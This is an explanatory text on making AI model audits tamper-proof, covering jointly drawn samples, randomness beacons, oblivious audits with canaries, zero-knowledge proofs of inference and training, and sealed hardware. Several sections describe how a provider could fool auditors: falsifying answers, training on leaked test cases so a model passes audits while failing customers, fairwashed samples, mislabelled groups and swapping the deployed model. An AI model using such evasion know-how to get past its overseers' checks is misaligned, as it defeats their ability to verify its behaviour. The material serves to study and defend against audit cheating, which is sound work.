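For the lender, that is 0.07 × 1,000, or 70 answers out of 2,000.

These two dangers call for opposite precautions. Publishing the questions early lets everyone check whether the auditor chose them fairly, but it also lets the lender prepare. Keeping them secret prevents both. The solution is to control when each party learns the questions.

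### Drawing the sample jointly

Suppose the lender and the auditor have a pool of 20,000 applications, 10,000 from each group, and want to test 2,000 of them without letting either side choose. They can draw the sample together:

1. They number the applications and publish the list. If the applications are confidential, they publish a commitment to each one instead.
2. Each side secretly picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it.
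3. Once both commitments are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the commitments.
4. They add the numbers together, and a published program uses the result to pick 1,000 applications from each group.

With four-digit numbers, the lender might pick 7,431 and the auditor 8,902. The sum is 16,333, and they keep the last four digits, 6333. Real draws use much longer numbers, because four digits allow only 10,000 different samples. Whatever number one party picks, each possible result comes from exactly one choice by the other, so the result is random if either party's number is random. Without the commitments, whoever spoke second could pick a number that gave any result they liked.

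The draw protects the lender and the auditor from each other, but it does not protect a relying party if the two collude, because they can agree on their numbers beforehand. A consumer group could contribute a third number, and the result would be random as long as the group picked its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal.

### When someone refuses to reveal

Whoever reveals their number last sees the result before anyone else. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2019) describes how a participant who dislikes the result can claim that a system failure destroyed their number and hope for a new draw.

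A lender with a gap of 0.06 passes on about a third of random samples. It can run its model on the selected applications before it decides whether to reveal. If it can get one new draw by not revealing, its chance of passing rises to 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. With four new draws, it rises to 87%.

The simplest remedy is to count a refusal by the lender as a failed audit. Applying the same rule when the auditor refuses would be unfair, because a hostile auditor could then fail any lender by withholding its number. If the auditor refuses, the coordinator could instead appoint another auditor and keep a deposit from the first. Mell and colleagues mention a service that takes such deposits. A deposit deters refusal only if it is worth more to the participant than a better draw.

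Participants can also put their numbers in time-lock puzzles, which anyone can open with, say, an hour of computing. If everyone has to reveal their number within five minutes, nobody can solve a puzzle early enough to benefit, and a participant who refuses to reveal theirs only delays the result by an hour.

### Dice, lotteries and beacons

Another solution is to take the random number from a public source that neither side controls. According to NIST, doing this in audits keeps auditors from biasing the selection, or being accused of it, and keeps the people they audit from knowing the selection in advance.

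Election officials already use public dice rolls in audits. In Colorado in 2025, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number, which a computer program used to choose which ballots to check (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). The department explains that the counties had finished counting three days earlier, so nobody could adjust the results to suit the draw. In Georgia in May 2026, twenty participants each rolled one die (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026).

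Dice are convincing because everyone in the room can watch them, but they offer less protection than adding up numbers chosen by the participants if most of the participants cheat. One honest number makes the entire sum random, whereas if 19 of Georgia's 20 rollers had fixed their dice, the honest one would have left only ten possible samples.

A randomness beacon is an online service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. NIST runs one, but Mell and colleagues, who worked at NIST, point out that the operator of such a beacon, or someone who hacks it, can predict or influence its numbers. Other beacons divide the work among many organisations, so that nobody can predict the next number unless enough of them collude. Whatever the source, the auditor has to name the exact time or draw in advance. Otherwise, the auditor could wait for a number that suits it.

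In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe NoCherry, a protocol that selects items using a shared beacon, which publishes a number every three seconds. A company first commits to every item in a private dataset, such as a lender's loan files, and registers the list with several independent servers. Each server signs a receipt that records the time. A beacon number published later selects the items the company must disclose, and any item it fails to disclose counts as a failure. The draw is fair if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers records the time honestly. If all of them colluded with the company, it could wait for the beacon number, arrange its list to suit that number and obtain receipts with a false time.

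A lender might also register several versions of its list, get a different sample for each, and show only the version whose sample looks best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a sample of 100 drawn from 1,000 files, ten of which are bad. A single draw misses all ten bad files 35% of the time, but with five draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. To prevent this, the relying party fixes a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. Afterwards the relying party asks the servers which list they hold, so the lender cannot discard a bad draw without being noticed.

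Even a fair draw is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. A sample of 100 of the 1,000 files will almost certainly include a bad one if 50 are bad, but has only a 10% chance of doing so if just one is bad. The draw also can't pick files that the lender left off the list. If the lender lists only its mortgages, the beacon will pick randomly among those and never select any other kind of loan.

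Public random numbers can also be used to generate new questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests feeding a hard-to-guess public value, such as a lottery result, into an agreed program that generates test cases. Anyone can run the program and get the same cases. The provider has to freeze its model before the value is drawn, because otherwise it could train the model on the test. The generated cases also may not resemble real ones.

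Choosing each question based on the previous answers is sometimes more efficient than choosing questions at random. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an auditor that does this, looking for where the system treats groups most differently. A version of the method tolerates false answers as long as the provider corrupts each answer with a probability below one half. But nobody can draw such questions in advance, so a relying party would have to trust the auditor's choices unless the auditor published its program and all the answers to let others retrace those choices.

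### Collecting the answers before the draw

Once a beacon has selected the questions, the lender can work out what they are. This does no harm if the lender has already committed to its answers. It can run its model on all 20,000 applications and commit to each decision before the beacon publishes its number. It then opens the 2,000 selected decisions, and anyone can compute the gap. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry this way for a benchmark of video models, in which institutions will commit to test cases and the models' responses before the draw.

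An auditor may still want to hide which answers it reads. For example, it may know the correct answers to some questions and want to reuse those questions next year.

### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the owner learning which entry it was. The crudest method is to download the whole database. This would require the lender to reveal 20,000 decisions instead of 2,000, which would make its model easier to copy.

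A better method uses two copies of the database, held by organisations that do not share information. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model approved application 5. It picks a random set of applications and asks the first organisation whether the number of approvals in that set is odd or even. It then asks the second organisation about the same set with application 5 added, or removed if it was already there. If the two answers differ, the model approved application 5. If they match, the model refused it. Each organisation sees only a random set, so neither can tell which application the auditor is checking, but they could find out by comparing their sets.

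With a single database, the auditor can use homomorphic encryption, which allows others to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To fetch the third of four decisions, the auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends them to the lender. The lender multiplies each by its decision in the same position, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and adds up the results. If its decisions are 1, 0, 1, 1, the sum is

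0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

The lender never sees this 1, because it gets only an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. It also can't tell which of the auditor's four numbers was the 1, because they all look random when encrypted. The lender has to include every decision in the calculation, because it could skip one only if it knew that the auditor did not want it. The calculation therefore takes longer for large databases, although newer methods do most of the computation in advance.

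### The oblivious audit

The protocol by Godinot and colleagues builds a fairness audit on this technique:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to the whole table of answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample, fetches those answers by private information retrieval and computes the gap. It can also check that the replies come from the table to which the provider committed.

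Because the lender does not know which answers will count, it has to falsify answers throughout the pool. Reducing the gap to 0.05 across all 20,000 applications takes 700 false answers instead of 70. Even then, the lender would fail about half the time, because many random samples would have a slightly larger gap than the pool. To pass 95% of the time, it would need more than 1,000 false answers.

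To catch these false answers, the auditor includes some "canaries", questions to which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider falsifies a share f of its answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance that at least one exposes the provider is

1 − (1 − q × f)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognize a canary. With 50 canaries that the lender never recognizes, the auditor catches it 83% of the time in an ordinary audit and about 93% of the time in an oblivious one. The improvement is modest because detection depends on the share of false answers. The lender has to falsify about fifteen times as many answers, but their share rises only from 3.5% to about 5%.

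Retrieving an answer takes little time. It took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds from a table of 8 gibibytes. The provider's largest task is answering all the candidate questions. A loan model can do this quickly, but it would be expensive for a system whose answers need long computations or expert grading.

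Godinot and colleagues simulated providers that wanted to hide half of their gap, using data on credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. Detection was highest on the reoffending data with race as the protected characteristic, where an ordinary audit with 50 canaries caught 68% of cheating providers and an oblivious one caught 90%. The figures were 20% and 36% for credit-card defaults and gender, and 1.5% and 2.8% for hate speech, where the smaller language group made up 8% of the data.

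Detection often roughly doubled, but this probably overstates the benefit. The theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, here 80%. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the simulated provider erased its whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. A provider that calculated its odds more precisely could often pass with fewer false answers, and the auditor would catch it less often.

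### What happens if someone leaks the selection

The oblivious audit assumes an honest auditor. It hides the questions from the provider, but it does not stop the auditor from picking an unrepresentative sample, making up the gap it reports or telling the provider what to expect. If a coordinator hands out the questions, anyone on its staff who sees them can also leak them.

If the sample leaks before the lender commits to its answers, the lender can again pass with 70 false answers. After committing, the lender can no longer change them. So nobody should choose the sample until the lender has committed. The auditor could commit to a secret number at the start, add it to a beacon number published after the lender's commitment, and use the sum to choose the sample. Even the auditor would then not know the sample before the lender commits, and the lender would not learn it during the audit.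 Afterwards, the auditor could reveal its number to prove that it used the right sample.

This does not protect the canaries, because the auditor has to know them in advance. If the lender learns which questions they are, it can answer those honestly and falsify others. In the formula, q then falls to zero, and so does the chance of detection. Several organisations could each contribute a few canaries without telling the others which ones, so a leak from one organisation would leave the remaining canaries useful.

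### Comparing audit answers with ordinary ones

Canaries are one way of checking whether the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A loan auditor could ask customers to share the decisions they received and include their applications in the test. With a public chatbot, the auditor could ask the same questions from an ordinary account. If 5% of the audit answers differ from those that ordinary users get, 60 random comparisons expose at least one difference with a probability of

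1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

In general, the number of comparisons the auditor needs is about three divided by the share of answers that differ. For the lender that falsifies 3.5% of its answers, the auditor would need about 85 comparisons, whether the lender has a thousand customers or a million.

*IMMACULATE* applies similar arithmetic to companies that sell access to language models. Suppose a company cheats on 10% of requests, and a check detects only one bad answer in a hundred. About 3,000 checks will catch the company with 95% probability, even if it handles billions of requests a day. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and identifies itself only after receiving the answer. If the company can recognize the auditor sooner, the guarantee no longer holds.

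Couteau and colleagues use random comparisons to reduce how much auditors must grade, since grading is often the expensive part of testing a chatbot. The company still needs on the order of 1/g² graded answers to estimate an average score to within g. But to misstate the average by g, it has to falsify at least a share g of the grades, and an auditor can detect that with on the order of 1/g random checks. If g is 0.02, the company grades thousands of answers and each auditor regrades only dozens. Because honest graders sometimes disagree, the method works only if g is more than twice their average disagreement.

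A single mismatch does not prove that the provider cheated, because chatbots' answers vary and the lender may have updated its model between the two answers. The auditor can learn more from the pattern of mismatches. If nearly all of them are group B applications that were refused outside the audit but approved during it, an update is an unlikely explanation, unless ordinary applicants in group B have also begun to get more approvals.

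### Spotting implausible answers

An auditor who cannot see the answers ordinary users get can still check whether the provider's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor that has its own dataset with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A competent lender's decisions should mostly agree with those outcomes. If the provider's answers disagree too often, the auditor concludes that the provider has altered them.

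The auditor has to keep this dataset secret, because a leak would make the check useless. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows exactly which answers the auditor considers plausible can always find a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair, if one exists.

A cheating provider can escape detection even when the test questions are secret. Each possible set of answers can be treated as a point in space. The plausible sets lie within a distance r of the outcomes in the auditor's dataset, and the perfectly fair sets form a flat surface at a distance d from those outcomes. A cheating provider moves from its true answers to the nearest point on the surface, which changes as few answers as possible. If the outcomes are perfectly fair, d is zero and the surface runs through the center of the plausible region. The provider's altered answers then always stay inside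 the region, and the auditor never catches it. If d is almost as large as r, the surface barely touches the region, and the auditor catches nearly every such change. The detection rate depends on the ratio d/r and the number of questions. The calculation assumes that an honest provider's answers always count as plausible. If that assumption fails, an honest company with an unusual model could be falsely accused.

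r has to be large when the task is hard, because honest models make many mistakes. Suppose good lenders' decisions disagree with later repayment in 15% to 25% of cases. If this lender normally disagrees in 18%, changing 70 of its 2,000 answers raises that to at most 21.5%, which is still within the range for good lenders, so the auditor has no reason to object.

Experiments with photographs of celebrities and census data on employment gave similar results. Providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. The amount a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they show, in which a model judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In the others, some unfairness remained undetectable however many questions the auditor asked.

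### Checking whether the sample was representative

Auditors sometimes have to work with data that the company selected, because law or confidentiality keeps them from seeing the rest. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines an arrangement in which the auditor computes a fairness measure from a sample the company provides. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can then demand the full dataset and test whether the sample represents it.

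The authority draws many random samples from the full data, each the same size as the company's sample, and measures how much each differs from the full data. If the company's sample differs by more than 95% of the random samples do, the authority treats it as suspicious. An honest sample will also fail this test about one time in twenty.

Lafargue and colleagues tried to beat these tests with samples designed to look fair, a form of fairwashing. They measured fairness by the ratio of approval rates, which must be at least 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. In three of seven datasets, they reached 0.8 without failing any of seven tests, even when the company had to hand over 20% of its data. In one dataset on income, the true ratio was 0.67, but the best undetected sample had a ratio of 0.95 when it contained 10% of the data and 0.84 when it contained 20%. In another, the true ratio was 0.30,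 and the best undetected samples of the same sizes had ratios of 0.54 and 0.42, which would still have failed the audit.

Cheating was easiest when the true ratio was already close to 0.8 or when favorable decisions were very rare, because the company then had to change little. The results assume that the company knows which tests the authority will use and can try many samples until one passes. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and several different tests, and they advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely.

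An authority that holds all the data could skip these tests and compute the ratio directly. For routine audits, it could instead have the company commit to the full dataset, then use a beacon to choose the sample. The authority would still need to check that the dataset was complete. For example, to check that the lender had not left out its personal loans, it could compare the number of loans on the list with the lender's financial accounts, but it would then depend on the people who audited those accounts.

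## Cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check

When the lender opens its decisions on the applications that a beacon picked, outsiders cannot tell whether its committed model made those decisions. Checking this requires access to the model and the applicants' files, which the lender will not publish. If an auditor does the check, everyone else has to trust the auditor's result.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can compute the result itself and prove to everyone that it did so correctly, while keeping the model and the files secret. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call this "verifiable testing". The lender proves a statement of this form:

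The model behind this commitment, run on the data behind that commitment by this published test program, gives this score.

Everyone can see the commitments, the program and the score, but only the lender knows the model and the data.

### The lender proves its own result

An audit of the lender would then have five steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model and another to its pool of 20,000 applications.
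2. A beacon number that comes out afterwards selects 1,000 applications from each group.
3. The lender runs its model on them and computes the gap. Its software also writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations and produces a proof that they all hold.
4. The lender publishes the gap and the proof.
5. Anyone can run a checking program, which takes the commitments, the beacon number, the test program, the gap and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

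If the gap in the sample is 0.12, the lender can produce a valid proof for 0.12 but not for 0.04. An auditor who invented totals of 560 and 520 approvals would have no proof of them. If an auditor falsely accuses a fair lender of discrimination, the lender can respond with the proof instead of asking the public to believe its own records.

The lender can reveal even less by proving only that the gap is at most 0.05. A missing proof should count as a failed audit, as should a refusal to reveal a random number.

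Somebody still has to choose the standard, write the test program and make sure that the data are genuine, but at least everyone can read the standard and the program.

### Why a false result fails the check

For each decision d, one of the lender's equations is d × (d − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Others tie each decision to the model's weights and the applicant's data, and one requires the approvals in group B to add up to the right total. The software rearranges every equation so that the right-hand side is zero. Call the left-hand sides e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The check combines them with a random number r:

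e₁ + e₂ × r + e₃ × r² + … = 0

If the lender calculated correctly, every e is zero, so the sum is zero for any r. If any e is not zero, the sum is a polynomial in r that, with a million equations, equals zero for fewer than a million values of r. If r is drawn from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false result passes with a probability of less than one in 10³².

Before the lender learns r, it commits to every intermediate value of its calculation in a form that lets it prove the sum with a short message, so the checker does not have to add up a million terms. The lender also mixes random numbers into those values so that the message reveals nothing about them except the sum.

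The lender must not be able to predict r. Suppose there were only two equations and a false result gave e₁ = 6 and e₂ = −2. The sum is then 6 − 2r, which is zero only when r is 3. A lender that knew r would be 3 could pass the check with this false result.

### Proofs for everyone and proofs for one auditor

In an interactive proof, the auditor picks r at random and sends it to the lender after the lender has committed to its values. The proof convinces the auditor, who knows that r was random, but it should not convince anyone else. If the two were colluding, they could have agreed on r = 3 beforehand, and the record of their messages would look just like an honest one.

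Some other proofs require a secret key to check, and whoever holds the key could have forged the proof. Cryptographers call these designated-verifier proofs, because they convince only the person the prover made them for. Both types protect the auditor from being deceived by the lender, but a dishonest auditor can still deceive the public by reporting a pass after watching the lender fail, or a failure after receiving a valid proof.

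The lender can make a proof that anyone can check by computing r itself instead of letting the auditor choose it. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the lender computes r by applying an agreed hash function, which scrambles data into a number of fixed length, to the commitments it has made. Anyone can repeat this calculation. Changing any committed value also changes r, so the lender cannot choose its values to suit r. The lender could secretly try one false result after another, hoping for an r that lets one pass, but at a trillion attempts per second it would need trillions of years.

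Interactive proofs remain common, partly because they often take less computation to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, as interactive. In the audit protocol that Luck and colleagues propose, the provider and the auditor also exchange messages, and the protocol ends with the auditor's verdict. A designer can instead use a publicly checkable proof within that protocol, and should if relying parties have reason to doubt the auditor.

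### ZKAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of cryptographic audits on modern neural networks. It is meant for cases such as a photographer who wants to know whether a company trained a model on copyrighted pictures. The company will not show the photographer its files, and the two may not agree on an auditor, so the paper's system, ZKAudit, works without one.

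In the first part, the company proves how it trained the model. It commits to every training example and posts the commitments in sorted order. A public random number then determines the order of the examples in training, because a malicious trainer who chose the order could make the model misbehave on particular inputs without anyone noticing. If no trusted public source of randomness exists, the company can derive the number by hashing its commitments. Starting from random weights or a public model, the company proves that each batch's update to the weights followed the published training method. It then publishes these proofs and a commitment to the finished weights.

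In the second part, a user sends the company an audit function F, a program that takes the training data and weights and returns an answer. The company runs F on the data and weights it committed to earlier and publishes the answer with a proof. F might search for pictures that resemble the photographer's, or count the examples from each demographic group.

The first part, the proof of training, is necessary whenever the question is about training data, because it shows that the model's weights came from the pictures on the list. Without it, the company could commit to a harmless collection of pictures it never used and truthfully prove that none of them are the photographer's.

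Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers from the MobileNet family and on a film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took 26 to 328 seconds for the classifiers, depending on model size and numerical precision. Proving a step for the recommender took 2 to 48 seconds. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second. The models had to use limited-precision arithmetic, but this reduced the image classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

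The team used such measurements to estimate the cost of proving whole training runs. Its largest image set had 15,557 photographs of skin diseases. At 328 seconds per photograph, proving one pass through the set would take one rented machine 59 days and cost about $1,800. Lower precision made training proofs much cheaper, and the cheapest one that stayed within one percentage point of normal accuracy cost $282.

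The audits themselves ranged from cents to thousands of dollars:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether the recommender ranks a film lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic check on 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| Training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect it | $8,456 |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the most expensive of these audits costs less than a thousandth as much as an average financial audit of a large American company. The comparison makes the cryptographic audit look too cheap, because that audit covers only a small film recommender, while the financial audit covers an entire corporation.

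ZKAudit hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture, or general layout. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training also disclose the training method, which is often a trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs also do not limit what the answers to the audit questions reveal. A competitor who could choose enough questions might learn a great deal about the model from the answers, so someone has to decide which questions the company must answer.

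### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs for small models now take little computing time. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a neural network with about 7,800 parameters on German credit data. Proving one decision took 0.74 seconds on a desktop computer, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. If the lender's model is a similar size, proving 2,000 decisions would take about 25 minutes.

Proofs are much harder to produce for large models. AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and one run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion of them.

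zkLLM needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Xia and colleagues. With seven billion parameters, it took 388 seconds in a test reported by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, produce proofs that anyone can check, but for the far smaller GPT-2, which took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

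Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system from November 2026 that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

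FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of a reply. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name, reports that proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds and checking the proof takes another 21. Proving 24 prompts together lowers the average to about 9 seconds per prompt.

The second system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), covers a whole reply, including the random choices a chatbot makes when it picks words. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Each proof is also about 135 megabytes, compared with a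 few kilobytes for ZKAudit's.

At Sable's price, an audit with 10,000 test answers of this length would cost $640 and take one chip about 11 days. Many auditors could afford that. Proving every reply from a popular chatbot that gives a billion such answers a day would cost $64 million a day.

Both systems also require the company to run a special version of its model that uses only whole numbers. In normal use, AI chips round fractions slightly differently from one run to the next, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The loss may be acceptable, but the company must also serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof applies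 only to that version.

Full proofs of training remain impractical for large language models. Xia and colleagues report that it takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, a method that saves compute by training only a small addition to an existing model. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a $50 million training run would cost $50 billion.

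*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by ignoring the training steps and proving that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses. One 512-token test took from 16 seconds for a very small model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, after a one-time commitment that takes about two minutes per billion parameters. These times cover only part of the model's calculations. The proof also does not show which data the company used, so it would not help the photographer.

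Methods with weaker guarantees need far less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a model's calculation in 6 milliseconds and reveals a small part of it for checking. It relies on an assumption about how neural networks behave as well as on cryptography, and it discloses some of the weights. With *Maverick*, the company does no extra work. The customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data and checks the answers against it, but nobody else gets a proof to examine. Sealed hardware also adds little computation, but anyone relying on it has to trust its manufacturer.

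### Passing the test and failing the customers

A proof about a model's results on test data does not show how the model treats people outside that data. Luck and colleagues describe an insurance company that saves money by denying claims and gets the auditor's test claims before it trains its model. The company adds those claims to the training data with the correct answers, along with slightly altered copies of each one labelled "deny". A decision tree trained on this data by a normal method gets the test claims right and denies nearly all others.

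In one experiment, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. A similar trick against fairness audits produced a demographic parity gap near zero in the test and near one in use. A proof of training does not help, because the company did train the model on the data it committed to. Statistical comparisons between the training data and the test data also failed to expose the trick, since the company could add extra copies of the test data until the two datasets looked alike. The attack provably works for decision trees, and early experiments suggest it works for neural networks too.

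Luck and colleagues then examined nine published proof systems. Three had no protection against such attacks. Another three would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as their designers had suggested. The three that resisted included FairProof, which checks individual fairness (roughly, whether similar people are treated alike), and OATH, which checks for gaps between groups. Both keep checking the model while it serves customers, so the company cannot prepare for a single test. Two of Luck's colleagues were partly judging their own work, since Nicolas Papernot had helped design two of the unprotected systems and Olive Franzese-McLaughlin was the first author of OATH.

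Their general remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data. With 10,000 new cases, an audit can pass a model whose true error rate is within the limit and fail one whose rate is more than four percentage points above it, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of either mistake. The provider usually sees the cases during the proof, so the auditor has to draw new cases for each audit, hide them with further cryptography, or keep testing on real customers' requests.

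This remedy does not work for every claim. Differentially private training, for instance, adds random noise so that no one person's data affects the model much. A company can defeat this protection by including a person's record many times, and its proof that it added the right noise will still be valid. If people signed their own records, the company could prove that each record came from a different person, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this efficiently.

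The lender's data can also be wrong in a simpler way, by listing applicants under the wrong group. Suppose the lender records 35 approved applicants from group A as group B, and 35 refused applicants from group B as group A. Each group still has 1,000 people, but group A now has 565 approvals and group B has 515. The gap in approval rates is exactly 0.05, and the lender can give a valid proof that it passes. To prevent this, someone independent of the lender has to check the group labels, or sign them before the lender receives the files.

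### Which model serves the customers

The lender might pass the audit with its committed model and then use a different one to decide real applications. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing it with sealed hardware that reports which model is running, with signed logs of every model the company loads, or with a running record of questions and answers that the company cannot later alter.

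The lender could also give each applicant a proof that the audited model made the decision. The applicant's software would compare the commitment in the proof with the commitment for the model that passed the audit. At 0.74 seconds per proof, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 21 hours of computing, so cost doesn't justify leaving the gap open for a model this small.

A chatbot company could instead commit cryptographically to each answer when sending it, then prove that the model it claims to use produced a few answers that a randomness beacon selects later. About 60 of these proofs would usually be enough to expose a company that used another model for 5% of its answers, the same number as for comparisons between audit answers and ordinary ones.

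Scaramuzza and colleagues propose a framework in which any change to the model or its settings invalidates all earlier proofs. This is the right rule, since a small change can alter who gets a loan, but a company that updates its model every week would need an audit every week.

### The set-up ceremony

Many proof systems, including the tested version of ZKAudit, depend on a public file created from a secret number, usually called τ (tau). The file contains encoded versions of τ, τ², τ³ and so on, which can be used in calculations but not decoded. Anyone who knew τ could forge proofs of false statements that would pass verification. If the lender and its auditor had created the file by themselves, outsiders could not rely on their proofs.

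To solve this, many people create the file together in a public ceremony. The first participant might pick the secret number 3, the second 5 and the third 7, which makes τ equal to 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The third participant knows the 7 but sees the earlier product, 15, only in encoded form. All three then delete their numbers. Someone would need every number to work out τ, so the file is protected if at least one participant chose a number at random and really deleted it. Real secrets are about 77 digits long, too long to guess.

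ZKAudit relied on a ceremony to which more than 75 participants had contributed. A consumer group can join such a ceremony, delete its own secret number and then trust the result without trusting any other participant. The file that this type of ceremony produces works for every audit function. Some other systems produce shorter proofs but need a new ceremony for each test program, which gives participants more chances to cheat or make mistakes.

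Some proof systems need no ceremony, including Sable and the one that *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes for a model from DeepSeek. ZKAudit can also use a method without a ceremony, but the proofs are larger. Systems that rely only on hash functions would probably also withstand quantum computers, whereas a powerful enough quantum computer could forge proofs in systems like the one used for ZKAudit. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for a bank's credit model because they expect an audit result to matter for only five to ten years.

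### Trust in the test and the software

A proof can be valid even when the test is poor. Under the four-fifths rule, for example, the lender could prove that it passes despite its gap of 0.12. Some parts of an audit also can't be turned into equations. METR based its assessment of Anthropic partly on interviews with employees, and a proof could confirm the arithmetic in the report but not that the employees answered candidly.

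The equations may also contain mistakes. Proof systems do arithmetic like a clock, returning to zero when they reach a large prime number. If that prime were 997, totals of 480 and 1,477 would look the same, and a lender could claim one when it had the other. In Solberg's system, the prime is about two billion and some intermediate values can reach one billion, so every step needs a proven limit that keeps the numbers from wrapping around. If a designer forgets one of these limits, a cheating company may be able to prove false results.

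Most customers and judges cannot check for such errors, so they will need experts to read the test program, confirm that the equations match it and try to produce false proofs. The experts could be biased too, but their work is easier to check than an ordinary auditor's because the program is public and rival experts can examine it. FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge, but the programs that carry out the protocol have only been through ordinary testing.

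Scaramuzza and colleagues say that proofs relocate trust, meaning that the auditor no longer has to trust the company's honesty but must trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the model. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the proof software or the computer that runs it. A relying party that wants to avoid trusting the auditor can at least run the checking program on its own computer, or choose between several independently written versions.

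## Running the audit in sealed hardware or by joint computation

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the lender's model secret, but the lender usually sees the test cases while it produces the proof. An auditor who has spent months writing questions for a chatbot may not accept that, because the company could train its next model on them. The auditor could ask for a copy of the model and run the test on its own computers. The company would probably refuse because the auditor might leak a model that was very expensive to build, and then the audit could not start.

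In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a copy of a leading model just to keep its test questions secret. Evaluators usually rely on the company's promise not to store their questions, but even an honest company can accidentally include them in its training data. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

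The two sides can put both secrets into a machine that neither can look inside, or split the calculation among several parties so that nobody sees either secret in full.

### Sealed hardware, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code and can prove to outsiders which code it ran. The lender's audit would have seven steps:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a test program. It runs the model on the auditor's applications, computes the gap in approval rates and outputs "pass" if the gap is at most 0.05.
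2. They publish the program and its fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and compare fingerprints.
3. Someone starts the program in the enclave. The chip computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is an attestation, and both sides check it before they send anything.
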